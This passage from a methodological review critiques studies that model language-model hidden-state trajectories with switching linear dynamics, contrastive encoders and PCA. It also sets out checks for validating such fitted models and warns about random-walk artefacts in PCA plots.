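| Smaller model of the same family, same task (Gemma 7B to 2B) | 0.55 | 190 |
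| Different family, same task | 0.33–0.48 | 240–350 |
| Different family, different task | 0.28–0.37 | 310–430 |

Performance drops much less when the task changes than when the model changes. According to the appendix, training and evaluation both used all the available trajectories for each combination of model and task, so the first row measures performance on the training data. This must account for part of the drop from the first row to the second.

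Overfitting could even explain the entire drop. If the transitions were split evenly, each regime would have about 180, and a training R² of 0.73 would correspond to about 0.55 on new trajectories from the same task. The samples were probably larger than that, because Llama 2 70B scored 0.65 even when the task changed from GSM8K to StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. But the table doesn't show that a new task is harder to predict than new trajectories from the old one. If it isn't harder, the fitted dynamics would be more general than Carson and Reisizadeh claim.

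Transfer between models requires common coordinates. Even models of the same width don't share coordinates, and the directions $V_k$ from Llama 2 70B can't be multiplied with the shorter state vectors of Mistral 7B. Carson and Reisizadeh don't explain how they solved this for the transfer tests or for the SLDS they fitted to all 40,000 transitions. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a later switching model with a learned encoder, describes Carson and Reisizadeh's regimes as belonging to individual models. That would avoid the problem for the main fit but not for the transfer tests.

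The simplest solution would be to run PCA on each model separately and match the components by rank, pairing Llama's first component with Mistral's first, but only the diagonal of M could then be expected to transfer. The paired components have no shared meaning, and the sign of each is arbitrary. Flipping a component's sign reverses the sign of the entries of M that link it to other components, but does not change its diagonal entry, which describes how it affects itself.

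If every component has a correlation of 0.65 between consecutive sentences, the rule "multiply by 0.65" gives an R² of 0.42 for any model and any choice of axes. The scores between families range from 0.28 to 0.48, so they could reflect a general tendency of states to return towards the mean rather than shared dynamics of reasoning. A researcher could test this by scaling the test model's 40 components to equal variance, rotating them randomly and measuring how much the score falls. Carson and Reisizadeh say the switching model often did better than a single linear rule in these transfers, but they don't give the figures.

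Differences in NLL between models are even harder to interpret, because they depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all 40 coordinates by 10 raises the NLL by 92 per transition, even when the forecasts are equally good. This doesn't affect comparisons within one model.

### Predicting induced false beliefs

In the last experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh tried to lead Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B into accepting false claims on twelve themes, and compared these runs with neutral ones. They collected about 3,000 trajectories of about 50 sentences each. After each sentence, they asked the model whether the claim was true and calculated a belief score, P(True)/(P(True) + P(False)). In most trajectories the score stayed near 0 or jumped to near 1, so Carson and Reisizadeh used three regimes, for factual, uncertain and false-belief states.

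Here the 40 components explained about 87% of the variance, compared with 50% in the main data. The themes were narrower, and the preprocessing differed, with every coordinate standardised before PCA and the components whitened afterwards. The longer trajectories also suit a switching model better, because with about 50 transitions in each, the model has far more past evidence about the current regime.

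They compared the SLDS with a single linear rule and with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that keeps a memory of earlier states. The main text and the results table give the same results for the SLDS but different results for the baselines.

| | SLDS (Llama / Gemma) | GRU | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state R², in the text | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.45 |
| Next-state R², in the table | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
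| Accuracy on the final belief, in the text | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.62–0.78 for all baselines | 0.62–0.78 for all baselines |
| Accuracy on the final belief, in the table | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.52 |

The SLDS performs best in both sets of figures, but its lead over the GRU in R² for Llama is about 0.15 in one and 0.24 in the other. The GRU can represent more complicated dynamics than the SLDS, so a large gap may mean that the GRU had too little data or tuning. A large gap would also appear if the SLDS used smoothed regime probabilities, because these depend on later states, which a GRU that reads the states in order has no access to.

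The final-belief accuracy measures whether the SLDS correctly predicts that the belief score will end above 0.5 after 50 sentences. Carson and Reisizadeh don't say how early in the trajectory they make this prediction. An accurate prediction from the tenth sentence would be more impressive than one from near the end, which would mostly read off a belief the model already holds. They also don't report the accuracy of predicting only from whether a run included the misleading material. If that material usually worked, this simple rule might have an accuracy close to 0.88.

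Their simulations reproduced the timing and size of the belief shifts, but most of the movement came from outside the learned dynamics. At chosen steps they displaced the simulated state by a fixed amount estimated from the real misleading runs, and without these displacements the rapid shifts disappeared. The simulation therefore shows that the fitted regimes can carry a shift to a stable end once it has begun, but not that the SLDS can predict when a shift will begin. They didn't run an unprojected version on these data either, although it would have had a much better chance with about 150,000 transitions, roughly four times as many as in the main experiment.

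### Do regimes correspond to phases of reasoning?

Regimes can improve a forecast even if they have nothing to do with reasoning. In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar fitted SLDS models to layer 16 states from 997 solutions to maths problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. They compared the inferred regimes with labelled phases of reasoning using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the regimes reveal nothing about the phases and 1 if they determine them. The score never exceeded 0.005. The regimes instead followed position in the text and token type.

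Position could play the same role in the sentence-end data. The first sentences usually restate the question and the last ones give the answer. Since the trajectories have about four steps and the model has four regimes, some regimes could simply correspond to step number. Giving the single-regime model the sentence number as an extra input would show how much of the gain from 0.58 to 0.74 remains after accounting for position.

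Gupta and Kumar conclude that reasoning is a continuous process without discrete phases, but their other findings support a narrower conclusion. The state did shift slightly at the boundaries between phases. The directions that best distinguished the phases were unrelated to the principal components with the most variance, which they suggest is why PCA discards the signal. If so, the phases may be real, and the SLDS may have missed them because of the subspace. The 40 components that Carson and Reisizadeh chose could have the same problem.

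## Learning the subspace instead of using principal components

Gupta and Kumar suspect that principal components discard the directions that distinguish phases of reasoning. If so, a researcher can train a network to find better coordinates. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced CEBRA, which does this for recordings of neurons by comparing pairs of states. Harrasse and colleagues adapted CEBRA to language models and fitted switching models in the coordinates it learned.

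### How the contrastive encoder works

CEBRA trains an encoder that turns each state h into a short vector z. For each reference state, training picks one positive sample, which the encoder should place nearby, and many negative samples, which it should place farther away. Harrasse and colleagues use the states at sentence ends. Their positive sample comes from a neighbouring sentence in the same solution, and their negatives come from distant sentences in that solution or from other problems.

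The encoder scales each z to length 1, so the product z·z′ of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The loss for a reference z with positive $z^+$ and negatives $z^-$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z^+/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z^+/\tau}+\sum_{z^-}e^{z\cdot z^-/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from among all the candidates. A lower temperature τ makes small differences in similarity count for more. With τ = 0.2, a positive with cosine 0.9 and nine negatives with cosine 0.1, the probability is 86% and the loss is 0.15. An encoder that sent every state to the same point would have a 10% chance of picking the positive and a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3, so collapsing the states does not lower the loss.

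The choice of pairs determines what the encoder keeps. Schneider and colleagues explain that if the positives and negatives are both spread evenly over some factor, such as which animal a recording came from, the encoder learns to ignore that factor. If positives share a factor and negatives don't, the factor helps the encoder tell them apart, so the encoder tends to keep it.

Unlike PCA, CEBRA depends on the order of the states. Its encoder is also nonlinear, so strictly speaking it learns curved coordinates instead of a subspace. *BRAID* (2025), which compares methods for modelling neural activity, points out that CEBRA learns neither explicit dynamics nor a way to convert z back into the original data. The researcher has to fit the dynamics afterwards.

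### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning. In three pairs, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the reasoning version was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The fourth pair was Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The models solved mathematics problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP, and general-knowledge problems from MMLU-Pro. For each model, Harrasse and colleagues fitted a switching linear model to the encoded states and chose the number of regimes by BIC.

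Their most consistent finding is that reasoning models have more "differentiated" transitions between regimes. They measure differentiation by how far each regime's transition probabilities are from being equal. But if there are K regimes and staying in the same regime is the only transition with a probability above 1/K, this distance is exactly the probability of staying minus 1/K. The table applies this formula to their averages, with K as the effective number of regimes, which gives less weight to regimes the model rarely uses.

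| Model pair | Effective regimes, base → reasoning | Probability of staying | Staying − 1/regimes | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

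The formula reproduces every reported value to within 0.02, so the distance adds almost nothing to the other two measures. In two of the four pairs, the distance rises only because BIC selected more regimes. Reasoning models usually write longer solutions, and BIC tends to select more regimes with more data, so some of that increase may not reflect richer dynamics.

Switching between regimes improved prediction modestly on GSM8K and MATH-500, raising the one-step R² by 0.04 to 0.12 over a single linear rule in the same coordinates. The gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six comparisons, which fits poorly with the claim that reasoning training creates a richer set of regimes.

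Several linear rules can also outperform a single linear rule when the system never switches, because together they can approximate one curved rule. In *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024) trained contrastive encoders on a simulated Lorenz system, which is nonlinear but has no regimes. The encoder trained together with a switching model recovered the system's true coordinates with an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the encoder trained with a single linear rule.

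### A condition for beating principal components

Harrasse and colleagues derive a condition for when CEBRA should predict better than PCA. It starts from an upper bound on the squared prediction error of a switching model:

$$\text{error} \le \text{noise} + (K-1)\,e^{-B}M.$$

B measures how well separated the two most similar regimes are, and M is the largest squared difference between two regimes' predictions. The last term therefore limits the cost of applying the wrong regime's rule. With subscripts C for CEBRA and P for PCA, they conclude that CEBRA has the lower error if and only if

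$$B_C - B_P > \log\frac{M_C}{M_P}.$$

This doesn't follow, because the method with the lower upper bound can still have the higher error. The condition also omits the noise term, which generally differs between the two sets of coordinates, and it depends on units. Multiplying all the principal components by 10 leaves B unchanged but makes $M_P$ 100 times as large, which lowers the right-hand side by 4.6 and favours CEBRA, although the forecasts are no worse. CEBRA's vectors always have length 1, so unless the principal components are on a similar scale, the condition partly reflects the difference in scale.

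The condition held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models and 4 of 16 for base models, although the paper's appendix includes a remark that it held in every case.

Appendix E.4 of the paper compares the methods directly, but only in plots. PCA with a switching model was competitive with CEBRA in predictive gain in some settings, but it used more regimes and switched between them more often, which Harrasse and colleagues describe as over-fragmentation. They prefer CEBRA for its balance of predictive gain and persistent regimes. Persistence is a questionable criterion, because an encoder that places neighbouring sentences close together makes persistent regimes more likely. Nobody knows how persistent the true regimes are, if they exist. The comparison doesn't include a model fitted to the full activation space.

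### Why R² in a learned space can mislead

In the earlier six-coordinate example, R² over the kept coordinates was highest when the model kept only the most predictable one. An encoder can raise R² the same way, by discarding whatever is hard to predict, but this doesn't add to what we know about the network's next state.

Contrastive training encourages this kind of selection. Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference via Interpolation* that, under certain assumptions, the expected future vector z is a linear function of the current one. Their encoder includes a learned matrix for moving forward in time and doesn't fix the length of z, so the result doesn't apply directly to CEBRA as Harrasse and colleagues use it. But it shows that a good linear fit after contrastive training can come partly from the training objective.

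We therefore can't use R² values from different studies to rank their coordinates. On GSM8K and SVAMP, the switching models of Harrasse and colleagues had an R² of 0.24 to 0.48 for reasoning models and 0.45 to 0.65 for base models. Carson and Reisizadeh reported 0.74 with principal components, but the difference doesn't show whether PCA or CEBRA is better.

Another weakness of learning the encoder before the dynamics is that the loss doesn't depend on the order within a pair of neighbours, so it is the same for clockwise and anticlockwise rotation. González Laiz and colleagues proved that a contrastive encoder trained without a dynamics model can't in general recover the true dynamics, even if they are linear. In their simulations of switching systems, fitting the dynamics afterwards recovered the true coordinates with an R² of 0.77, compared with over 0.99 when they trained the encoder and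 a switching model together. The two-stage method worked well when the noise was much larger than the predictable movement, but then there is little predictable movement to model.

The encoder may also learn which solution a sentence belongs to instead of how the reasoning progresses. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) trained encoders on videos of a moving dot, where each video had its own fixed noise pattern. When the negatives came from other videos, the encoder learned the noise pattern, and with strong noise the dot's position was almost impossible to recover from z. Longer videos didn't help. Taking the negatives from the same video solved the problem, because the noise pattern no longer distinguished them from the positive.

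The topic of a written solution could have the same effect as the noise pattern. Suppose 90% of the variance in z is between solutions and the movement within each solution is completely random. Successive states then have a correlation of 0.9, and a single linear rule has an R² of 0.81 without predicting any of that movement. Harrasse and colleagues draw some negatives from the same solution, which should reduce this effect, but the negatives from other problems still reward the encoder for storing the topic.

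A fair comparison has to give both methods the same target. *Learning to Linearize Under Uncertainty* (2015) trained networks to make video frames follow straight lines in a learned code. Because a code can be perfectly predictable and carry almost no information about the frame, the networks also converted the predicted code back into a frame and were penalised for the error there. Harrasse and colleagues could have done something similar, since they trained a linear decoder from z to the full activation space for one of their interventions. They could have decoded the forecasts and scored CEBRA, PCA and a full-space model on the same held-out activations.

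### What the controls rule out

Comparing the switching model with a single linear rule in CEBRA's space supports using several rules there, but it can't show that this space is better than another, because both models benefit from coordinates that are easy to predict.

In one control, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each solution before fitting the switching model. Instead of outperforming a single linear rule, the switching model then did worse in all 12 fits on GSM8K and MATH-500, with an R² between 0.05 and 0.44 lower. This can happen if the model often applies the wrong regime. The result also makes it less likely that the original gain came from leaked information about the next state. Harrasse and colleagues calculate regime probabilities from the whole trajectory, as Carson and Reisizadeh do in their appendix, which could cause such a leak, but a gain from that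 source should have survived shuffling.

The shuffling test shows that the regimes depend on the order of the sentences. But the encoder may have exaggerated the effect of that order, because Harrasse and colleagues trained it on the unshuffled solutions and didn't retrain it for the test. Retraining it on shuffled solutions would show how much structure the method can create from random sequences.

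Another control trained the encoder to place randomly chosen, non-adjacent sentences from the same solution close together, instead of neighbouring sentences. The reasoning model still had a higher probability of staying in a regime than the base model in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But for Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, that probability fell from 0.74 to 0.50 in the base model and from 0.82 to 0.76 in the reasoning model. Part of the persistence, especially in the base model, therefore came from pairing neighbours. Harrasse and colleagues don't report R² for this control. The control still rewards the encoder for identifying the solution, because both sentences in a positive pair come from the same one.

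They report that PCA, which uses no pairing, also showed the broad difference between base and reasoning models. This is good evidence that contrastive training didn't create the difference, but it also means CEBRA wasn't needed to find it.

To test whether the encoder works on new material, Harrasse and colleagues applied an encoder trained only on GSM8K to the other benchmarks without retraining it, and fitted a new four-regime model to each. Among GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro, a model fitted to one benchmark predicted the others better than a single linear rule did, so the encoder had not just memorised its training solutions. The similarity scores for the models' transition probabilities were at least 0.85 among these three benchmarks. This is weaker evidence, because two four-regime models would score 0.84 if one stayed in its current regime with probability 0.8, the other with probability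 0.6, and both otherwise switched at random.

The last two controls concern the comparison between base and reasoning models. In the first, Harrasse and colleagues varied a prior on the transition probabilities, which they describe as encouraging persistence, and the results barely changed. In their published formula, however, the prior adds the same amount to every transition, so it would make staying in the same state less dominant. In the second, they kept only GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved, about 1,100 for each of two pairs. The probability of staying was still higher in the reasoning models, so the difference isn't just between right and wrong answers. It was 0.69 against 0.56 for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and 0.90 against 0.71 for the 14-billion-parameter pair.

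### Surplus regimes

The test with correct answers and the test with non-adjacent pairs both used five regimes for every model. This may be a problem because Harrasse and colleagues prove in the same paper that if a model has more regimes than it needs, the data no longer determine its probability of staying in a regime.

The proof splits a regime into clones with the same linear rule and noise as the original, so they all predict the same next state. The probability of entering the original regime is divided among the clones, and each clone leaves for the other regimes with the original probabilities. When the original model would have stayed in the regime, the new model can stay in the same clone or move to another. The clones' probabilities always add up to the original regime's probability, so every sequence of states has the same likelihood as before.

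The probability of staying, however, falls by

$$\pi_r\,T_{rr}\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the share of time spent in the original regime, $T_{rr}$ is its probability of staying, and δ is the average probability of staying in the same clone rather than moving to another. Suppose a model has two regimes, each used half the time and each with a 0.8 probability of staying. If we split one into two equally common clones and choose between them at random, δ is 0.5 and the overall probability of staying falls from 0.8 to 0.6. No amount of data could show which version is right.

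Using BIC to choose the number of regimes offers some protection against clones, because they add parameters without improving the fit. Fixing the number at five removes this protection, and the effect could differ between base and reasoning models. For Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, the fits with BIC used 3.6 effective regimes in the base model and 6.6 in the reasoning model, and persistence was higher in the base model (0.81) than in the reasoning model (0.75). With five regimes for both, the order reversed, with 0.74 for the base model and 0.82 for the reasoning model. The theorem shows that clones are possible, but the fitting procedure may not have found them, and the two analyses may have used different layers. Still, the base model probably had surplus regimes in the second analysis, which could account for its lower persistence.

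### Swapping, transplanting and pruning

Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether the regimes are useful. In the first test, they kept the fitted rules but randomly reassigned them to regimes. This substantially reduced R² in every setting, most of all in later layers. They call this an intervention, but it changes the fitted model, not the network. Reassigning the rules would also reduce R² if the regimes were arbitrary pieces of a smooth curve. For example, if we approximate x′ = x² with one line for negative x and another for positive x, swapping the lines makes the forecasts much worse, even though the system has no regimes.

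Applying the whole model fitted to one member of a base and reasoning pair to the other member lowered R² by an average of about 0.10 in each direction. This was a 25% reduction when base dynamics predicted reasoning trajectories and a 17% reduction in the opposite direction. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that reasoning dynamics partly include the base dynamics, but the percentages differ because the reasoning models had a lower R² to begin with.

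The transplant changes the base model's activations as it generates text. Every 20 tokens, the procedure encodes the base model's state, finds the nearest regime of the reasoning model and picks the most likely next regime. It then pushes the activation in the direction predicted by that next regime's rule. Regimes are persistent, so the most likely next regime is usually the current one, and most pushes favour staying in it.

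Harrasse and colleagues tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the transplant, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts ranged from 22% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on SVAMP to 60% for the same model on GSM8K. They compare this with a baseline that is zero only because of how they selected the problems. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, and still has a 34% chance of solving it in eight new attempts without the transplant. The experiment needed new attempts without the transplant, and others with pushes of the same size in random directions.

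The pruning method, PrefixGuard, is the most practical use of the regimes. It starts four solutions with the reasoning model and stops each at a quarter of the token budget. It scores them using the encoded states and the regimes, penalizing time spent in regimes previously associated with wrong answers. It then finishes the best one, generates some new solutions and chooses a final answer with another fixed score. PrefixGuard outperformed self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several solutions, in 11 of 12 model-benchmark combinations. The average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. If the two methods were equally good and the results independent, PrefixGuard would have about a 0.3% chance of winning at least 11 times. The individual gains are less certain, because each benchmark contributed only 18 to 50 hard problems, and seven of the 11 gains were smaller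 than the larger of the two methods' standard deviations.

PrefixGuard's results suggest that the encoded states contain information about whether a solution will succeed. Harrasse and colleagues didn't test a version that used principal components or one that scored the full activations directly, so the results don't show that a learned space is needed to extract this information.

The regimes also correspond to the content of the text, which matters more for choosing coordinates. Harrasse and colleagues had a language model label each sentence with a stage of reasoning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Gupta and Kumar found almost no relation between regimes and phases, so CEBRA may preserve a signal that their method missed. But the two studies used different models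 and measures, and the 78% would be weaker evidence if that regime also contained most of the other sentences. To test whether the encoder makes the difference, one could fit switching models to the same solutions with both CEBRA and PCA, then compare each set of regimes with the same labels.

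## Checking a fitted model

Many of the doubts about the experiments so far come from checks that the papers skipped or didn't describe. The table lists these checks in the order a researcher would run them.

| Check | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| Split the data by prompt before computing anything | Test data influenced the basis or the fit |
| Choose k and the regularisation on separate validation data | The best setting won partly by luck |
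| Compare training error with held-out error | The model overfits, or lacks something it needs |
| Score every model on the same coordinates | The score leaves out what the model can't predict |
| Compare with other subspaces and a tuned full-space fit | The gain doesn't come from the chosen subspace |
| Forecast several steps ahead | Small errors build up, or the state lacks information |
| Put predicted states back into the network | Small errors have a large effect on the output |
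| Compare patterns and interventions with controls | A pattern or effect has no corresponding mechanism |

### Splitting, tuning and held-out error

The split into training and test data comes first because the mean, the scaling, the cutoff for extreme states and the principal components can all carry information from the test data. All states from one trajectory belong on the same side of the split, as do trajectories from repeated answers to the same question or from near-duplicate questions.

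Running PCA before splitting the data can, by itself, greatly inflate the share of test-set variance that the components capture. For example, the first 40 principal components of 1,000 independent states of pure Gaussian noise in 2,048 dimensions capture about 10% of the variance of those states, but only 2% of the variance of new states. If a researcher ran PCA on all 1,000 states and then split them, the components would capture about 10% of the variance in the test set too.

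Choosing k, the ridge penalty or the number of regimes requires a third group of prompts for validation. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, but their validation R² values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best score will then be about 0.037 too high on average. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because all the settings are scored on the same prompts and their errors are correlated. The final score should come from test prompts that were not used to choose the settings. For error bars, the researcher should resample whole prompts, not single transitions.

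If the error is much higher on held-out prompts than on training prompts, the model overfits. A smaller k, a stronger penalty or more prompts should narrow the gap. If both errors are high, the model probably lacks something, and its held-out errors can help identify what. If the discarded coordinates predict those errors, the subspace leaves out information that the model needs. If earlier states predict them, the model needs memory. If squares and products of the kept coordinates predict them, it needs nonlinear terms. These follow-up regressions need their own held-out prompts, since a regression on 2,000 discarded coordinates can easily overfit too.

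### Scoring in the same space

Suppose a subspace holds half of the variance of the next state, and a model predicts that half with an R² of 0.8. Outside the subspace it predicts only the mean, which has an R² of 0. Its overall score is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.4.$$

A full-space model with an overall R² of 0.6 is therefore more accurate, even though 0.8 looks better in a table.

The subspace model may still predict the kept coordinates better. For example, the full-space model's score of 0.6 could be the average of 0.7 inside the subspace and 0.5 outside it. If the subspace model scores 0.8 inside, using it there and the full-space model outside would give 0.65, more than either model achieves alone. Reporting separate scores for inside and outside the subspace would show this.

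The overall score also depends on what the subspace model predicts for the discarded coordinates. If these coordinates have constant variance and a correlation of 0.7 between steps, predicting no change gives an R² of 0.4 on them and raises the overall score to 0.6, the same as the full-space model's. With a correlation of 0.9, the overall score rises to 0.8. All the subspace models in a comparison should therefore make the same default prediction outside their subspaces.

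### Isolating the value of the subspace

Carson and Reisizadeh's ablation includes only one unprojected switching model, and its regularisation is unknown, so the ablation can't show whether principal components are a good choice or whether any reduction in parameters would have helped. A better test would compare principal components with four alternatives, all of which predict the change in the state and default to "no change".

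| Alternative | What the comparison with principal components shows |
|---|---|
| Persistence | Whether the model predicts any movement |
| Full-space ridge regression with a tuned penalty | Whether dropping dimensions is better than shrinking them gradually |
| Reduced-rank regression of the same rank | Whether directions chosen for prediction are better than those chosen for variance |
| Random subspace of the same rank, averaged over several draws | Whether the choice of directions matters |

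The researcher should repeat the comparison with, say, 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 training prompts, using the same test prompts each time. Sudjianto and Burakov's condition for Gaussian inputs gives a rough estimate of how much data a full-space fit needs to do better. If a 40-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space misses a signal equal to 10% of the noise variance, an unpenalised full-space fit would overtake the subspace fit at about 22,000 independent transitions. If the missed signal were 1%, it would take about 203,000. A well-tuned ridge regression should catch up sooner.

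If the subspace model's lead over the full-space model shrinks as the data grow, its advantage is that it needs less data. A lead that persists with very large samples would suggest a problem with how the full-space model was fitted, because every linear subspace model is a special case of the full-space model.

*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) provides further baselines for trajectories across layers. At each of 13 depths in Pythia-160M, it averages each vocabulary token's hidden states over a corpus, which gives 25,268 trajectories in 768 dimensions. It then projects the trajectories onto 16 shared components, fits a rule with noise for each layer and predicts the steps of held-out tokens.

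The baselines for a fitted model are Gaussian distributions of steps that ignore the current state. The first uses the same distribution at every layer, the second has a separate mean and variance for each layer, and the third adds correlations between coordinates. A model that outperforms only the first may have learned only that the average step differs between layers. Comparison with these baselines tests the model's rule for movement but does not test the choice of subspace.

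### Forecasting several steps ahead

A multi-step forecast starts from one real state and feeds each prediction back into the model. It can distinguish between rules that look almost identical one step ahead. In one example, a coordinate has constant variance, and its next value is 0.95 times the current one plus new noise.

| Rule | R² one step ahead | R² ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
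| Multiply by 0.90 | 0.9000 | 0.30 |
| No change | 0.9000 | 0.20 |

An error in the multiplier barely affects the prediction over one step, but after ten steps the second rule's prediction is only 58% of the correct value. The persistence baseline also gets less accurate as the number of steps grows, so the researcher has to recalculate it for each number of steps.

Chaining predictions can also reveal that the state lacks information. Suppose half of a coordinate's variance comes from the topic, which stays the same throughout an answer, and the other half is new at each sentence. The coordinate's values at any two sentences in the answer then have a correlation of 0.5. A one-step regression multiplies the coordinate by 0.5, so chaining it for three steps multiplies the coordinate by 0.125, but the best three-step multiplier is still 0.5. The chained forecast has an R² of 0.11, while a regression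 fitted directly to sentences three steps apart has an R² of 0.25. Averaging several earlier values would help, because it gives a better estimate of the topic.

When a language model samples its tokens, one state can lead to many continuations. Generating several from the same point shows how much of the forecast error is unavoidable. A switching model must also forecast its regimes, using only its transition probabilities and the states up to the starting point.

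### Replacing a real state with the predicted one

Squared error treats all directions alike, but the network may be much more sensitive to some than to others. To measure the effect of the errors on the output, a researcher can:

1. Run the network on a held-out prompt and record its token probabilities.
2. Predict the state at a chosen layer from an earlier one.
3. Run the network again with the predicted state in place of the real one.
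4. Calculate the KL divergence between the original and new probabilities.

The divergence should be measured for other replacements as well as the forecast. Suppose it is 2.0 for the average state, 0.9 for the real state projected onto the subspace, and 1.0 for the forecast. The forecast is then almost as good as the subspace allows. Most of the remaining divergence comes from the discarded directions, so a better rule within the same subspace would help little.

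A small divergence is not enough to validate the fitted model, because attention in later layers can recover the missing information from other positions. The network may also correct the altered state. When Fernando and Guitchounts moved states to new points in the middle layers, the trajectories largely recovered, which they suggest may be a form of self-correction. Replacing the state with the average state at the same layer shows how much divergence an uninformative state causes.

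The test is less informative for final-layer states, such as those in Carson and Reisizadeh's data. A token's final-layer state is not used in the computation at other positions, so replacing it changes only the probabilities for the next token. To find out whether the network can continue a line of reasoning from a predicted state, a researcher would have to fit and replace states in earlier layers.

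### Regular curves from random steps

PCA plots of trajectories often show smooth arcs, but these can appear even if every step is random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied the random walk

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t,$$

where the steps ξ are independent and have mean zero. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, the random steps are almost at right angles to each other and have similar lengths. The distance between two points on the walk then depends almost entirely on the number of steps between them, so all such walks have nearly the same shape.

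Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that in a long random walk of n steps, the coordinate along principal component j at step t is proportional to cos(πjt/n). Component j accounts for 6/(π²j²) of the variance, so the first component accounts for 61%, the first two for 76% and the first 12 for 95%, even though the walk has no preferred direction.

The first coordinate moves steadily from one side to the other, while the second goes down and comes back. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more elaborate Lissajous curves. In a simulated random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves closely matched the formula. If the walk also drifts in a constant direction, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as before. A pull towards the centre spreads the variance more evenly across the components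 but leaves their wave-like shapes intact.

Trajectories across layers resemble random walks because the residual stream is a running sum with far more dimensions than layers. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* mentions plots of activations by layer that people interpreted as two processes, one growing with depth and one peaking in the middle layers, but a random walk produces the same picture.

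Using many prompts doesn't necessarily rule out a random walk, because the prompts pass through the same weights and may share an average path that can itself resemble one. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports smooth curves ordered by depth in three instruction-tuned models and calls them a "layer-aligned geometric trajectory". A shared path made of random steps would also look smooth and be ordered by depth, so the curves alone are not evidence of an organised computation.

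### Smooth signals and suitable controls

PCA can produce oscillating components even when the steps in a trajectory aren't random. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a result by Shinn that this happens when signals are smooth in time or shifted relative to each other. PCA components summarise the variance as efficiently as possible, and slow waves summarise almost any smooth signal well, so very different data sets can have similar components.

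*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains how even a single signal can produce several components. Suppose every neuron follows the same bump-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i is shifted in time by a small amount $\tau_i$. Its activity is

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of its response. PCA can then find a second component shaped like the derivative z′(t). Plotting the two against each other gives a loop, although there is only one signal. The same could happen in a transformer if some coordinates respond to a piece of information a layer or two later than others.

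Some regular curves do reflect structure in the text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) assumes that how often two words such as months or years occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in time. It predicts that the words' embeddings will vary in waves, so years should trace Lissajous curves and months a closed loop. Word embeddings and the internal representations of language models both agree well with the theory. The curve contains information about dates, but it comes from the statistics of language and doesn't show how the network computes with dates.

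A good control for a curve has to keep the structure of a running sum. Fernando and Guitchounts found that their loops disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers, but that shuffle also destroys the smoothness that any running sum has. Shuffling the changes between states and adding them up again would be a stricter test.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses a control of this kind on trajectories from a method for compressing tokens. The control builds random walks by shuffling the step lengths of the real trajectories and giving each step a random direction. The real trajectories of a 135-million-parameter model needed an average of 13.1 principal components to explain 99% of the variance, compared with 14.7 for the random walks, so most of their low dimensionality could come from the running sum. The trajectories of Llama 3.1 8B needed more components than the random walks, with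 an average of 82.8 compared with 51.3.

Testing a model's forecasts helps guard against this artefact. The best forecast of a random walk is no change, known as persistence, so a fitted model can't really outperform it on new walks. If prompts share an average path, the average step at each layer is a fairer baseline than persistence, because it captures that path without using the current state.

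A turning point in a PCA plot can be meaningful if another measurement supports it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to changes in transformers during training. It warns about Lissajous curves and treats the trend in its plots as meaningful only because it matches a trend in the models' loss on unfamiliar data.

### Patterns in the data and patterns in the computation

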